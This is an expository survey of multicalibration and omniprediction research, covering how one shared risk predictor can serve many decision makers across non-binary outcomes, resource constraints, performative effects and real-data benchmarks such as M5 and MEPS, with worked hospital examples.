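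Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, studied what a shared predictor can guarantee when risks differ between populations. It can't be optimal in every population, since each has its own p*. They let the test functions depend on the outcome as well as the record, using weights t(x, y)/s(x, y) that compare how common each combination is in the target and source populations. If a predictor is multicalibrated for these weights, with an average squared error of at most α within its pools, then no post-processing of its predictions can lower the squared loss in any target population by more than 2√α. This limits the loss from misreading the predictions, but a model trained on the target population may still predict better.

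Suppose half of the patients at both hospitals arrive by ambulance. At the first hospital, these patients have a risk of 0.6 and the others 0.2. The second hospital uses ambulances for routine transfers, so the risks are reversed. A predictor that uses this feature can't be calibrated at both hospitals. Predicting 0.4 for everyone is calibrated at both, and post-processing can't improve it. However, its squared loss is 0.24, compared with 0.20 for a local model.

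A good predictor of this kind may not exist. If the list of weights includes the outcome y itself, a multicalibrated predictor would have to predict every outcome exactly. The hospital also needs to know the weights, and because they depend on y, it can't estimate them from unlabelled records as it can under covariate shift. It needs outcomes from the new population or an assumption about which risks might change.

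## What if the outcome is not a yes or no?

Every guarantee so far assumes that the outcome is either 0 or 1. Then we can write any loss as ℓ(a, 0) + y·Δℓ(a), so the expected loss of an action depends only on the probability that y is 1. A user who knows this probability can compare all the actions. But hospitals also need to predict numbers, such as the cost of a stay, and categories, such as a diagnosis. For these outcomes, one number per patient is usually not enough.

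The 2021 paper by Gopalan and colleagues gives an example in which y is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise falls uniformly between 0.8 and 1. Suppose y is the share of the next month that a discharged patient will spend back in hospital. An actuary with squared loss should report the mean, which is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. (The paper prints 0.45, which is probably a mistake.) An actuary with absolute loss should report the median m, which solves 0.4 + 0.6 × (m − 0.8)/0.2 = 0.5 and is about 0.83.

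Suppose a second patient is certain to spend 54% of the month in hospital. This patient has the same mean as the first, but a median of 0.54. With absolute loss, the actuary should report 0.54 for the second patient. For the first patient, reporting 0.54 has an expected loss of 0.432, compared with 0.377 for reporting the median. A predictor that outputs only the mean gives both patients the same value, so post-processing that value cannot produce a different report for each.

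### What the predictor has to report

Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues (2024), in *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions*, studied which facts about y a shared predictor should report. In one of their examples, a retailer sells an item for $1 and buys it at a wholesale price c that changes from day to day. If the retailer stocks an amount a and demand is y, the loss is c·a − min(a, y). Stocking a little more costs c per unit and pays off only if demand exceeds a, so the retailer should keep adding stock as long as the probability of that is above c. If demand follows the distribution in the hospital example, the best stock varies widely with the price:

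| Wholesale price | Best stock | Expected profit | Profit from stocking the mean, 0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.347 | 0.216 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.054 |

A forecaster who doesn't know the price in advance can still help the retailer by reporting the probability that demand exceeds a, for each value a on a fine grid.

The general recipe is to look for a short list of functions of the outcome, s₁ to s_n, such that for every loss in the family and every action

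ℓ(a, y) ≈ r₀(a) + r₁(a)·s₁(y) + … + r_n(a)·s_n(y)

to within ε. Averaging over y shows that the expected loss depends, up to ε, only on the averages of s₁(y) to s_n(y). The 2024 paper calls these averages sufficient statistics. For a yes-or-no outcome, y itself is the only one. Squared loss needs the averages of y and y², and even the second matters only for knowing the size of the loss, since the best action depends on the mean alone. For losses |a − y|^q with q even and at most D, the first D moments (the averages of y, y² and so on) are enough, but the paper shows that about √D of them come close.

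If we assume only that the losses change at a bounded rate as y changes, the predictor can divide the scale into 1/ε intervals and report the probability of each. A number of statistics of this order is also unavoidable. If the losses are also convex in y, as the retailer's are, the order falls to 1/ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The construction goes as follows for ε = 0.001, on a grid of 1,000 points with distances measured in grid steps:

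1. Any convex loss is a straight line plus a weighted sum of hinges, max(0, y − i), with one hinge for each grid point i. The slope can only rise from −1 to 1, so the weights add up to at most 2. It is therefore enough to approximate each hinge to within about one grid step.
2. Keep every tenth hinge as a statistic, which makes 100.
3. Any other hinge differs from the nearest one on the list by a sum of at most ten steps. A step is 1 if y is at least i and 0 otherwise.
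4. If each step is accurate to within 0.1, ten of them are off by at most one grid step in total. A method related to random projection approximates all 1,000 steps to this accuracy with about 1/0.1² = 100 statistics, up to logarithms.

No method can do much better, because even the absolute losses |a − y| require about 1/ε^(2/3) statistics. In *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, Lu, Roth and Shi (2025) state the bound with an extra factor of (ln 1/ε)^(4/3), which matters in practice. If the hidden constants are equal, the convex construction needs fewer statistics than plain intervals only when ε is below about 0.0002.

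The proof with simulated outcomes has to change when the predictor reports several statistics, because there may be no distribution with those statistics. For example, no outcome has a mean of 0.5 and a mean square of 0.2, because the mean square must be at least the square of the mean, which is 0.25. The 2024 paper therefore draws each patient's simulated outcome from the real outcomes of patients with the same predictions. Calibration and multiaccuracy, applied to the statistics, are then enough for omniprediction, as before.

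But calibrating a whole list takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible lists grows exponentially with the length of the list. The 2024 algorithm runs in time about exp(1/ε^(2/3)) for convex losses, compared with exp(1/ε) for plain intervals. At ε = 0.01, the exponents are about 22 and 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Several possible outcomes

With K possible diagnoses, the predictor should report their probabilities, p₁ to p_K. The expected loss of an action a is p₁·ℓ(a, 1) + … + p_K·ℓ(a, K), so these probabilities determine the best action for every loss. Reporting K − 1 of them is enough because all K add up to 1.

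Calibration again drives the number of records needed. Here it means that among all patients with the same list of probabilities, each diagnosis occurs as often as the list implies. If the predictor rounds probabilities to multiples of 0.1, there are 11 possible lists for two diagnoses and 8,008 for seven. For K diagnoses, rounding to about ε leaves on the order of 1/ε^(K−1) lists. As in the earlier calculation for a single probability, the noise in the calibration error with n records is about the square root of the number of pools divided by n. With one pool per list, setting this noise equal to ε gives n of order 1/ε^(K+1), which matches the earlier 1/ε³ when K is 2.

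For yes-or-no outcomes, threshold calibration avoids the extra factor because every proper loss is a mixture of planners' losses. Gibbs and Tibshirani, citing 2023 work by Kleinberg and colleagues, note that for three or more outcomes, no finite-dimensional family of losses can generate every proper loss in this way. In 2025 they left open whether efficient algorithms for omniprediction exist in this setting.

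In *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction*, Hu, Tian and Yang (2026) gave an algorithm that needs about K/ε^(K+1) records, however many features each record has. It covers the losses of generalised linear models, which include all proper losses after a change of scale, and its benchmark rules are linear scores of bounded size. The best earlier bound, which follows from the work of Lu and colleagues, was about 1/ε^(4K+2) records and allowed only finitely many benchmark rules.

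The algorithm is a game like the ones described earlier, in which the learner must choose a prediction each round that keeps both the calibration error and the multiaccuracy error small. The two goals are compatible here because both errors are linear in the difference between the prediction and the outcome, though Hu and colleagues show that two such goals can be achievable separately but not together. For any weighting of the two errors, the minimax argument from the planners' game then guarantees a lottery over predictions that keeps their weighted average small. The learner can find this lottery by linear programming over the grid of lists, which takes time of order 1/ε^(2K).

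Exponential growth in K is unavoidable for any method that works through full calibration and multiaccuracy, because a known lower bound for calibration alone grows exponentially. Two calibration algorithms from 2025 partly get around this. For a fixed ε, the number of rounds they need grows only polynomially with K, but the exponent increases as ε shrinks. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) proves that when K is large, an online forecaster needs a number of rounds exponential in a power of 1/ε. Hu and colleagues doubt that these algorithms can easily incorporate multiaccuracy.

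Omniprediction itself may need fewer records. In November 2026, Bateni and colleagues gave a method for smooth losses and linear benchmark rules, based on fitting a few linear scores by least squares. It needs about 1/ε² records for two or three outcomes, and about 1/ε^(K−1) for K outcomes when K is larger. The table compares the two bounds at ε = 0.1, leaving out logarithms and constants, though some of the constants grow with K.

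| Possible outcomes | Lists in steps of 0.1 | Hu and colleagues (2026) | Bateni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 66 | 30,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 286 | 400,000 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 8,008 | 700 million | 1 million |

The second bound covers fewer losses. It excludes ordinary log loss, for instance, which becomes infinite when the predictor gives probability 0 to something that happens. Bateni and colleagues proved a lower bound of 1/ε² for every K, so the right exponent for four or more outcomes is unknown in general. They settled it for some special kinds of record. If a record says only which category on a list a patient belongs to, 1/ε² records are enough for any fixed K.

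### Calibrating only what changes a decision

A user with few actions ignores most of the differences between lists of probabilities. Suppose a dermatologist can only treat or not treat. The expected loss of each action is linear in the probabilities, so a flat boundary divides the possible lists into those that lead to treatment and those that don't. With more actions there are more regions, and their boundaries are still flat. Zhao and colleagues defined decision calibration in 2021 to use this fact. For every user with at most a given number of actions, the predictions must be right on average within each of the user's regions:

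sum over actions a of ‖E[(y − p(x))·1[the user takes action a]]‖ ≤ ε

Here y is a list with a 1 for the actual diagnosis and 0 for the others, and ‖…‖ is the length of a vector. Errors for different predicted lists can cancel within a region, as the errors of neighbouring predictions do under threshold calibration. With two outcomes and two actions, the regions are the two sides of a cut-off, so the condition is the same as threshold calibration.

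This is enough for a user to act as if the predictions were correct. The average of the predicted lists in the dermatologist's treatment region also lies in that region, because the boundary is flat. Decision calibration makes this average match the actual frequencies of the diagnoses among those patients. So treating is the better action for them as a group, and the calculated loss is correct.

There are infinitely many possible users, but each user's regions depend on only a few numbers, 14 in the case of two actions and seven diagnoses. A sample whose size is polynomial in the number of actions, the number of outcomes and 1/ε is therefore enough to check all users at once. Zhao and colleagues repair a predictor much as the earlier boosting method does. In each round they find the division into regions with the largest total error and shift the predictions in each region by that region's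 average error. The process stops after on the order of (number of actions)/ε² rounds. Finding the worst division exactly is hard, so in practice they replace the sharp regions with smooth ones and use gradient descent. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that, under standard complexity assumptions, no algorithm can check decision calibration in time polynomial in the number of outcomes, even for users with two actions.

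Zhao and colleagues tested the repairs on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images in seven categories, with a neural network that was about 90% accurate. With a loss based on medical knowledge, the network's predictions greatly understated the hospital's actual loss. After the repairs, the calculated and actual losses almost matched. The researchers also tried 500 randomly generated losses with three actions. Within about five rounds, the gap between calculated and actual loss fell below that of Dirichlet calibration, an established method, but the losses themselves improved only slightly. On ImageNet, with 1,000 categories and 40,000 images for the repairs, the benefit was smaller and overfitting was a bigger problem, although Dirichlet calibration did far worse.

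The small improvement in losses fits the theory. Decision calibration guarantees that no user would do better by applying another user's decision rule to the same predictions. This guarantee does not cover rules that use the patient's record. For omniprediction, the predictor must also be multiaccurate for the benchmark rules' recommendations.

### Numerical outcomes without full calibration

Lu and colleagues combined these ideas for outcomes made up of d numbers, such as a patient's pain, mobility and days in hospital. They first find statistics that make the losses nearly linear. They then require the errors in these statistics to balance among the cases where a user takes action a and a benchmark rule recommends action b, for every user, rule and pair of actions. This guarantee is stronger than omniprediction because the rival can use a different benchmark rule for each action the user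 takes. The guarantee holds for forecasts made one at a time, and the method gives a randomised predictor when the samples are independent.

With n statistics and T patients, the error from learning is about √(n/T), ignoring logarithms and the number of actions. The number of distinct users grows exponentially with n, but the error depends only on the square root of that number's logarithm. Approximating the losses to within δ adds about δ to the error. If the losses depend on d numbers and have a bounded rate of change, a grid uses n = 1/δ^d statistics, and the two errors are equal when δ = T^(−1/(d+2)). Keeping the error within about ε therefore takes about 1/ε^(d+2) patients.

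For a single number this is 1/ε³, the first polynomial bound for such losses, which need not be convex. At ε = 0.1 it means about a thousand patients for one number and a trillion for ten. The exponent falls for some families from economics, where y lists the quantities of d goods:

- Constant-elasticity utilities raise a weighted sum of powers of the quantities to a further power β. If β is a whole number, multiplying out the expression gives d^β statistics.
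- Cobb-Douglas utilities multiply powers of the quantities together. This is the exponential of a weighted sum of logarithms, which a short polynomial approximates well.
- Leontief utilities depend only on the scarcest good relative to need, as when a clinic can use no more syringes than it has vaccine doses.

| Losses | Statistics | Patients for tolerance ε |
|---|---|---|
| One number, convex, bounded rate of change | 1/ε^(2/3) | 1/ε^(8/3) |
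| d numbers, bounded rate of change | 1/ε^d | 1/ε^(d+2) |
| Constant elasticity, whole-number β | d^β | d^(3β)/ε² |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1/ε^(ln d) | 1/ε^(2 + ln d) |
| Leontief | 1/ε^((6d+8)/(d+2)) | 1/ε^((18d+24)/(d+2)) |

The table leaves out logarithms, the number of actions and, in the last two rows, factors that grow exponentially with d. With ten goods, the exponent of 1/ε is 12 for the general family, about 4.3 for Cobb-Douglas and 17 for Leontief. The special bound for Leontief utilities is therefore worse than the general one at ten goods, and its exponent is smaller only with 16 or more goods.

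All these bounds depend on the number of statistics, and some simple families of losses, such as the retailer's losses for all possible stock levels, need infinitely many to be represented exactly. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, asked whether decision calibration can avoid this dependence. They showed that checking a predictor can't avoid it if users always take the action that looks best. Even with two actions, telling a decision-calibrated predictor from one with a sizeable error takes at least on the order of √n records for n statistics. The proof uses outcomes with a small bias that looks like noise unless one knows which user's regions to examine. The bound doesn't apply to learning, because predicting the average for everyone is always decision-calibrated, but existing methods for learning better predictors all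 rely on such checks.

The dependence on n disappears if users respond smoothly, choosing each action with a probability proportional to exp(−β × its calculated loss), where β now sets how sharply they respond. With β = 50, a user facing two actions whose calculated losses differ by 0.1 picks the worse one less than 1% of the time. Economists have long used this rule to model imperfect decision makers. It adds at most (ln A + 1)/β to the calculated loss of a user with A actions, or about 0.03 for two actions at β = 50. Tang and colleagues give an algorithm that makes any existing predictor decision-calibrated for such users. The number of records it needs is polynomial in 1/ε and the number of actions, and grows as 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε⁶ for their finite-sample version of the 2021 algorithm.

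## Which decisions fall outside the guarantee?

An omnipredictor's guarantee covers users who decide about each patient separately, whose loss depends only on the action and the outcome, and who want a low average loss. Many real users don't fit this description. A hospital may have too few beds to decide about each patient separately, or a treatment may change the risk that the model predicts. Researchers have found ways to handle most of these cases, but these methods usually need a stronger predictor, more data or advance knowledge of the users.

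### When patients compete for the same resources

In the three-group hospital, a quarter of the patients have a risk of 0.9, half have 0.4 and a quarter have 0.1. The planner (θ = 0.2) wants to arrange follow-up for groups 1 and 2. If the nurses can follow up only half of all patients, the best plan is to treat group 1 and half of group 2, chosen by lottery, at an average loss of 0.135. If group 1 made up half of the patients, the nurses would have no time left for group 2. The right action for a patient with a risk of 0.4 therefore depends on how many other patients have a higher risk, so no function of the prediction alone can determine that action, even if the prediction is p*.

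*Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Livni Navon and colleagues, 2023) replaces the post-processing rule with a planning problem. In the simulated hospital, where the predictor generates the outcomes, the user looks for the plan with the lowest loss that meets the constraints. A plan is a table with an action, or a lottery over actions, for each combination of group and prediction. The user must know how common each combination is, and the hospital can estimate these shares once, from records without outcomes. With ten groups and 20 predicted values there are 200 shares, and estimating them with a total error of 0.05 takes about 200/0.05² = 80,000 records, leaving out constants. A computer can then solve the planning problem quickly as a linear or convex programme.

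In the real hospital, the plan then meets the constraints to within ε, and its loss is at most ε above the loss of the best rule in H that meets them exactly. If no rule in H meets them, the guarantee doesn't apply. The proof can swap real and simulated outcomes as before because each constraint is also an average over patients. A cap on follow-up doesn't depend on outcomes, so a plan that meets it in simulation also meets it in the real hospital. A requirement that patients who will have the event have the same chance of treatment in every group does depend on outcomes, so the predictor's errors can affect how closely the plan meets it.

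The hospital must fix the groups before training, but not the losses or the constraints. What the predictor has to satisfy depends on how complicated these are:

| Losses and constraints | Examples | Conditions within each group |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, with Δℓ linear in the action | Squared loss, absolute loss, caps on treatment, equal treatment rates | Calibration, and multiaccuracy for H |
| Convex, with a bounded rate of change | Fourth-power loss | Calibration, and multicalibration for H |
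| Any with Δℓ between −1 and 1, for finitely many actions | A third of patients must get each of three doses | Calibration, and multiaccuracy for whether h(x) = a, for each action a |

An example from the same paper shows why the conditions must hold within groups. Two wards, A and B, each have two equally common kinds of patient. Actions are amounts of treatment between 0 and 1, the loss is |a − y|, and H contains a single rule:

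| Ward | True risk | Rule's action | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The predictor is perfectly multicalibrated for this rule over the whole hospital, and without constraints it matches the rule's loss of 0.5. If the average treatment must be 0.375 in ward A and 0.125 in ward B, as it is under the rule, the loss rises to 0.5625 because the plan can't distinguish patients within a ward and gives everyone there the same amount. The true event rates are 0.25 in ward A and 0.75 in ward B, and the predictor's errors in the two wards cancel only in the hospital-wide average.

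Equal treatment rates also don't ensure that the right patients get treated. A ward can meet a required rate by treating its lowest-risk patients, and this can even lower a badly chosen loss. Hu and colleagues give conditions under which some optimal plan never gives a patient less treatment than someone in the same group with a lower prediction. The loss must be convex, and more treatment must never raise the loss if the event happens or lower it if the event doesn't. In each group, the event rate must rise with the prediction, and there can be only one constraint of a simple linear kind.

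### When a constraint runs over time

The planning problem covers a whole population at once, but some users have to meet a constraint over many successive decisions. *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (Bechavod, Lu and Roth, 2025) describes electricity users who act on price forecasts, such as a manufacturer that must run its machines long enough to meet a quota and a grant-funded organisation with a fixed budget.

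In their method, each user starts with a list of possible actions and always takes the one with the highest predicted utility. Once the actual price is known, the user permanently removes every action that would have broken a constraint in that round. A user can therefore break a constraint at most once with each action, so five actions allow at most five violations, however long the process runs. Actions that meet the constraints in every round stay on the list, and the user's regret against the best of them is of order √T after T rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

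The forecaster has to know every user's utilities and constraints, because the forecasts must be unbiased over the rounds in which each user takes each action. The benchmark is also narrow, since it includes only actions that meet the constraints in every round. A single unusual price can exclude an otherwise excellent action, and if every action fails in some round, there is nothing left to compare with. Mannor and colleagues showed in 2009 that when an opponent chooses the outcomes, no method can match a broader benchmark of actions that meet the constraints on average over time.

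Three weeks later, *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (Bechavod, Lu and Roth, 2025) widened the benchmark to include sequences of actions that change occasionally and only have to meet the constraints of the current round. Users keep no list and take the best action among those that would meet the constraints if the forecast were correct. This requires constraints that are linear in the predicted quantities. The proof needs a guarantee for every interval of rounds, and 1,000 rounds contain about 500,000 intervals. The earlier bound on violations grew in proportion to the number of intervals and would be useless here, while the new bounds grow only with the logarithm of that number, which is about 13. In exchange, total violations can now grow with time, though more slowly than the number of rounds.

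### Objectives that are not averages

The guarantee still holds for a doctor who is risk-averse about individual patients, because the doctor can assign a higher loss to bad outcomes and minimise the average loss as before. It can fail if the objective depends on how losses are distributed across all patients, not just on their average.

Some objectives of this kind are functions of a few averages. For example, a hospital might want to minimise the average loss in its worst-off ward. If switching between real and simulated outcomes changes each ward's average loss by at most ε, it also changes the largest average by at most ε. Hu and colleagues extend their results to any function of averages that changes at a bounded rate. But this requires that neither the real nor the simulated averages be much larger than the other, so constraints that previously only had to be convex must be linear.

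The guarantee partly covers quantile criteria. Suppose at most 5% of patients may have a loss above 0.5. The share of patients above that limit is the average of a yes-or-no loss, so the last row of the table of conditions covers it. But the guarantee doesn't extend to the quantile itself, which can jump when the share changes slightly. For example, if the planner's loss is 0.8 for a miss and at most 0.2 for every other result, raising the share of misses from 5% to 5.1% moves the 95th percentile of the losses from at most 0.2 to 0.8.

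A strict worst-case criterion cannot be repaired this way. To be certain that no untreated patient has the event, a hospital would have to know which patients have a risk of exactly 0. A predictor that gives 0 to patients with a true risk of 0.001 can pass every test with a tolerance of 0.01, and it changes the average of any loss between 0 and 1 by at most 0.001. Yet among 10,000 such patients, about ten will have the event. If the hospital saw 3,000 patients without an event, it could be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.001, but no number of patients can show that the risk is 0.

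### When the loss depends on the patient

The cost of a wasted appointment may be higher for patients who live far away. Suppose half of the patients live near the hospital and have a risk of 0.1, while the other half live far away and have a risk of 0.5. The planner's cut-off is 0.2 for nearby patients and 0.4 for distant ones. If H contains only "treat everyone" and "treat no one", the lazy prediction of 0.3 for everyone is a perfect omnipredictor for every loss that ignores distance. But this planner would act on it by treating exactly the wrong half:

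| Plan | Loss, nearby patients | Loss, distant patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the prediction of 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Treat everyone | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Treat no one | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Act on the true risks | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The omnipredictor does worse than both crude rules it should match. The action now depends on both the prediction and distance, so calibration over all patients no longer ensures that replacing actual outcomes with predictions leaves the expected loss unchanged.

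Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, proved that two conditions are sufficient. Let z(x) be the information about the patient that affects the loss. The first condition is that the predictor is multicalibrated for z, so that its errors balance among patients with the same prediction and the same z. The second is that it is multiaccurate for the pair (h(x), z(x)), so that the benchmark rule's swap works too. If the errors in these conditions are at most ε₁ and ε₂, and losses lie between 0 and 1, the excess loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂.

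Both errors measure how well any test could tell real outcomes from simulated ones, given z. This is practical only if z has few values. If z were each patient's exact address, it could identify the patient, and the condition would force the predictor to almost equal p*.

When there are a few distance bands, a panpredictor that treats each band as a group also works, because the planner has an ordinary loss within each band. The panpredictor's tolerance in a band with share P_g is ε/√P_g. Weighted by the band's share, this becomes ε√P_g, which sums to about 3.2ε over ten equal bands.

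### When the prediction changes the outcome

So far we have assumed that the user's decision doesn't change the patient's risk, but hospitals predict readmissions in order to prevent them. Suppose follow-up lowers patient A's risk from 0.4 to 0.1 but patient B's only from 0.9 to 0.85. If a readmission is a loss of 1 and follow-up a loss of 0.1, follow-up cuts A's expected loss from 0.4 to 0.2 but raises B's from 0.9 to 0.95. The planner should follow up A and not B. Following up every patient whose untreated risk is above some cut-off can't produce this decision, because B's untreated risk is higher than A's.

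Past records can also mislead. If the hospital has always followed up patients like A, the records show a risk of 0.1. A planner who relies on that figure may stop the follow-up, which would raise the risk to 0.4.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on such effects, argues that they occur whenever a model's predictions concern people. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, studied the case where a decision changes the patient's outcome but not the patient's record or which patients arrive. The true risk is then a function p*(x, a) of the record and the action, and the predictor must estimate a probability p(x, a) for every action. The user chooses

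k_ℓ(x) = the action a that minimises p(x, a)·ℓ(a, 1) + (1 − p(x, a))·ℓ(a, 0)

The predictor is a performative omnipredictor with tolerance ε if, for every loss in L, the average loss from these actions is at most ε above that of the best rule in H. Each average uses the outcomes that occur under the actions taken. The losses can conflict completely, as when one user wants the event to happen and another wants to prevent it.

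Kim and Perdomo proved that such a predictor exists for any bounded losses and any H. Its size grows as 1/ε² and polynomially in the number of actions and the size of the programs that compute the losses and rules, however complicated p* is. They also gave an algorithm that learns one. Their proof again replaces real outcomes with simulated ones, but draws each simulated outcome with probability p(x, a), where a is the action the rule would take.

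The algorithm needs data from a trial that assigns each patient an action at random. To check a rule, it looks at the trial patients who received the action that the rule recommends. In one of the paper's examples, x and a are each 1 or −1 and the true risk is p*(x, a) = 1/2 + βxa. If β = 0.4, the risk is 0.9 when the action matches x and 0.1 when it doesn't. Logistic regression on x and a predicts 1/2 in every case, because under random assignment neither x nor a alone is correlated with the outcome. But 90% of patients whose action matched x have the event, so checking the rule "choose a = x" exposes the error.

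The number of trial patients needed grows polynomially with 1/ε and the number of actions, but only with the logarithms of the numbers of rules and losses. The number of searches through H is proportional to the number of losses, so the hospital has to list the losses in advance. A randomised trial may also be unethical if it withholds a treatment that works. Kim and Perdomo left open how to learn performative omnipredictors from ordinary records.

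A predictor that outputs a single probability can be calibrated even when its predictions change the outcomes, but calibration doesn't ensure that those predictions are good. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a randomised forecaster can be multicalibrated however people react, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n. But he also proved that such a forecaster can have the highest possible squared loss.

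Suppose that the announced probability of a bank run always becomes the true probability. A forecaster who announces 1/2 for every bank is perfectly calibrated in every group and has a squared loss of 1/4. Announcing 0 would prevent every run and announcing 1 would cause a run on every bank, but both have zero squared loss, so the user can't choose between them on accuracy alone. Kim and Perdomo's definition lets the loss depend directly on whether the event happens, so it can count a run as worse than no run.

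### When a better rule lies outside the benchmark class

The guarantee compares the shared predictor only with rules in H, and a hospital may leave a better rule out of H. In the two-ward example, a doctor with θ = 0.5 who acts on the prediction of 0.5 treats no one and has a loss of 0.25. The rule "treat only the patients in ward B with a risk of 1" has a loss of 0.125, but it isn't in H.

If the hospital finds such a rule, it can use the rule to improve the predictor. By the swap argument, no rule can do better than a threshold-calibrated predictor unless the rule's recommendations are correlated with the predictor's errors. Here the correlation is 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.125, which equals the excess loss. The repair method can therefore add the rule to H and continue from the existing predictor. It raises the prediction for these patients to 1, and recalibration lowers the others to 1/3. The doctor's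 loss is then 0.125, as low as with p*.

Starting with a larger H avoids some of these surprises, but it requires more records and a slower search. No choice of H helps when the user knows something that isn't in the record. Suppose patients with a certain record have an average risk of 0.3, and the predictor outputs 0.3 for them. The doctor notices that a quarter of them look frail. The frail patients have a risk of 0.75 and the others 0.15. Acting on the prediction, the doctor treats no one, at a loss of 0.15. Treating the frail patients would cut the loss to 0.0875. The predictor equals p* for these records, so it meets the definition with ε = 0, but the definition covers only rules that use the record.

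To correct the prediction, the doctor needs to know how much frailty changes the risk, and learning that takes data on new patients' outcomes. With ten predicted values, and patients either frail or not, there are 20 combinations. Estimating each event rate to within about 0.05 takes about 100 patients per combination, or 2,000 in total, and more if frailty is rare. So a user with such knowledge still has to collect data, but only enough to adjust the shared predictions.

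## How do shared and specialised models compare on real data?

The guarantees so far cover the worst possible population, so a method with a weak guarantee can still do well on an ordinary dataset. Gibbs and Tibshirani tested the 2023 repair method (boosting), the two-player game, and direct ensembling, which merges specialised rules in pairs. All three started from the same specialised rules, one for each of m cut-offs. The researchers reported the worst-off planner's excess loss compared with these rules. If this excess is zero, no planner would gain by switching to a specialised rule.

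The first test used artificial data from the earlier example, in which the measurement is 0.05, 0.45 or 0.85. Gibbs and Tibshirani fitted linear rules to 500 cases, combined them using separate samples of various sizes, and measured the excess loss on 2,000 new cases. They repeated this for 40 training samples. Boosting had the highest excess loss at every sample size, both with 16 cut-offs and with a number that grew with the sample size. The game did better than direct ensembling on small samples, and the two were almost equal on large ones.

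Boosting lost even though the researchers departed from its theory to help it. The theory suggests ignoring errors below a tolerance that includes a term of order n^(−1/10). With 1,000 records this term is 0.5, leaving out constants, so the method would make almost no repairs. They used 0.5 × √(ln m / n) instead, or about 0.026 for 1,000 records and 16 cut-offs. They also tried several settings for each method and reported the best one. This makes the game look better than it would in practice, because a hospital would have to set records aside to find a good learning rate. Direct ensembling always did best when its one setting was zero, so it needs no tuning.

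### The sales forecasts

The second test used real data from M5, a forecasting competition in which participants predicted daily sales at ten Walmart stores over 28 days. Gibbs and Tibshirani turned the forecasts of 43 leading participants into probabilities that a store would sell at least one unit of an item on a given day. The planner here could be a manager who decides whether to restock a shelf. The test had three steps:

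1. On 500 product-store pairs from day 7, find the forecaster with the lowest loss for each cut-off.
2. Use a sample from day 14 to combine these forecasters into one predictor.
3. Measure the worst-off planner's excess loss on 2,000 pairs from day 21.

The researchers repeated the test with 20 training samples and added a fourth method, which picks the single forecaster whose worst excess loss was lowest on the day-14 sample. This method has no guarantee, because there may not be one forecaster that is good at every cut-off. It still beat boosting, which again had the highest excess loss. With 16 cut-offs, the game brought the excess loss to nearly zero with 25 pairs, while direct ensembling needed more data to do as well.

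The game did well so early because it makes sensible predictions before it has seen any outcomes. It starts with equal weights on all 16 cut-offs, so its first predictions amount to a vote among the specialised rules, which are good forecasters. If the rules for 10 cut-offs recommend restocking, it predicts 10/16 = 0.625, which is above ten cut-offs and below six. The recalibration step probably hurt boosting. If 100 pairs are spread over 16 predicted values, each pool has about six pairs, and its observed event rate is typically off by about 0.2.

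This test favours a single forecaster in some ways. All 43 competitors issued full forecasts rather than rules for one cut-off, so each was already a kind of shared predictor. The three days are the same weekday in successive weeks, so conditions changed little. The specialised rules also came from only 500 pairs, so an excess loss of zero means matching those rules, not the best rules a larger sample could have found.

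### How close ordinary training comes

Instead of using these methods, most hospitals would train a model on log loss and perhaps recalibrate it. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, measured how far such models are from multicalibration. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. For each dataset they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as married people over 60, and reported the calibration error of the worst group. Models with repairs usually trained on less data, because the repairs need records that the model hasn't fitted.

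The table shows the worst group's error in predicting medical visits on MEPS, a US survey of medical spending with about 11,000 people. Hansen and colleagues used the original repair algorithm from 2018 and a family of game-based algorithms from 2023, and chose the best settings for each on validation data.

| Model | No repairs | 2018 repairs | Game-based repairs | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
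| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

No repair significantly improved the first three models, which tend to produce good probabilities, but the other three, which often don't, did improve. The 2018 algorithm has the same error and the same accuracy, 83.5%, in every row, probably because its best setting gave all the training data to the repairs, so the original model no longer mattered. Predicting "no" for everyone would be about 83% accurate, because only about 17% of the people in this dataset have the outcome. The neural network was 86.4% accurate without repairs, so a doctor with a cut-off of 0.5 would have been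 worse off with the repaired predictor.

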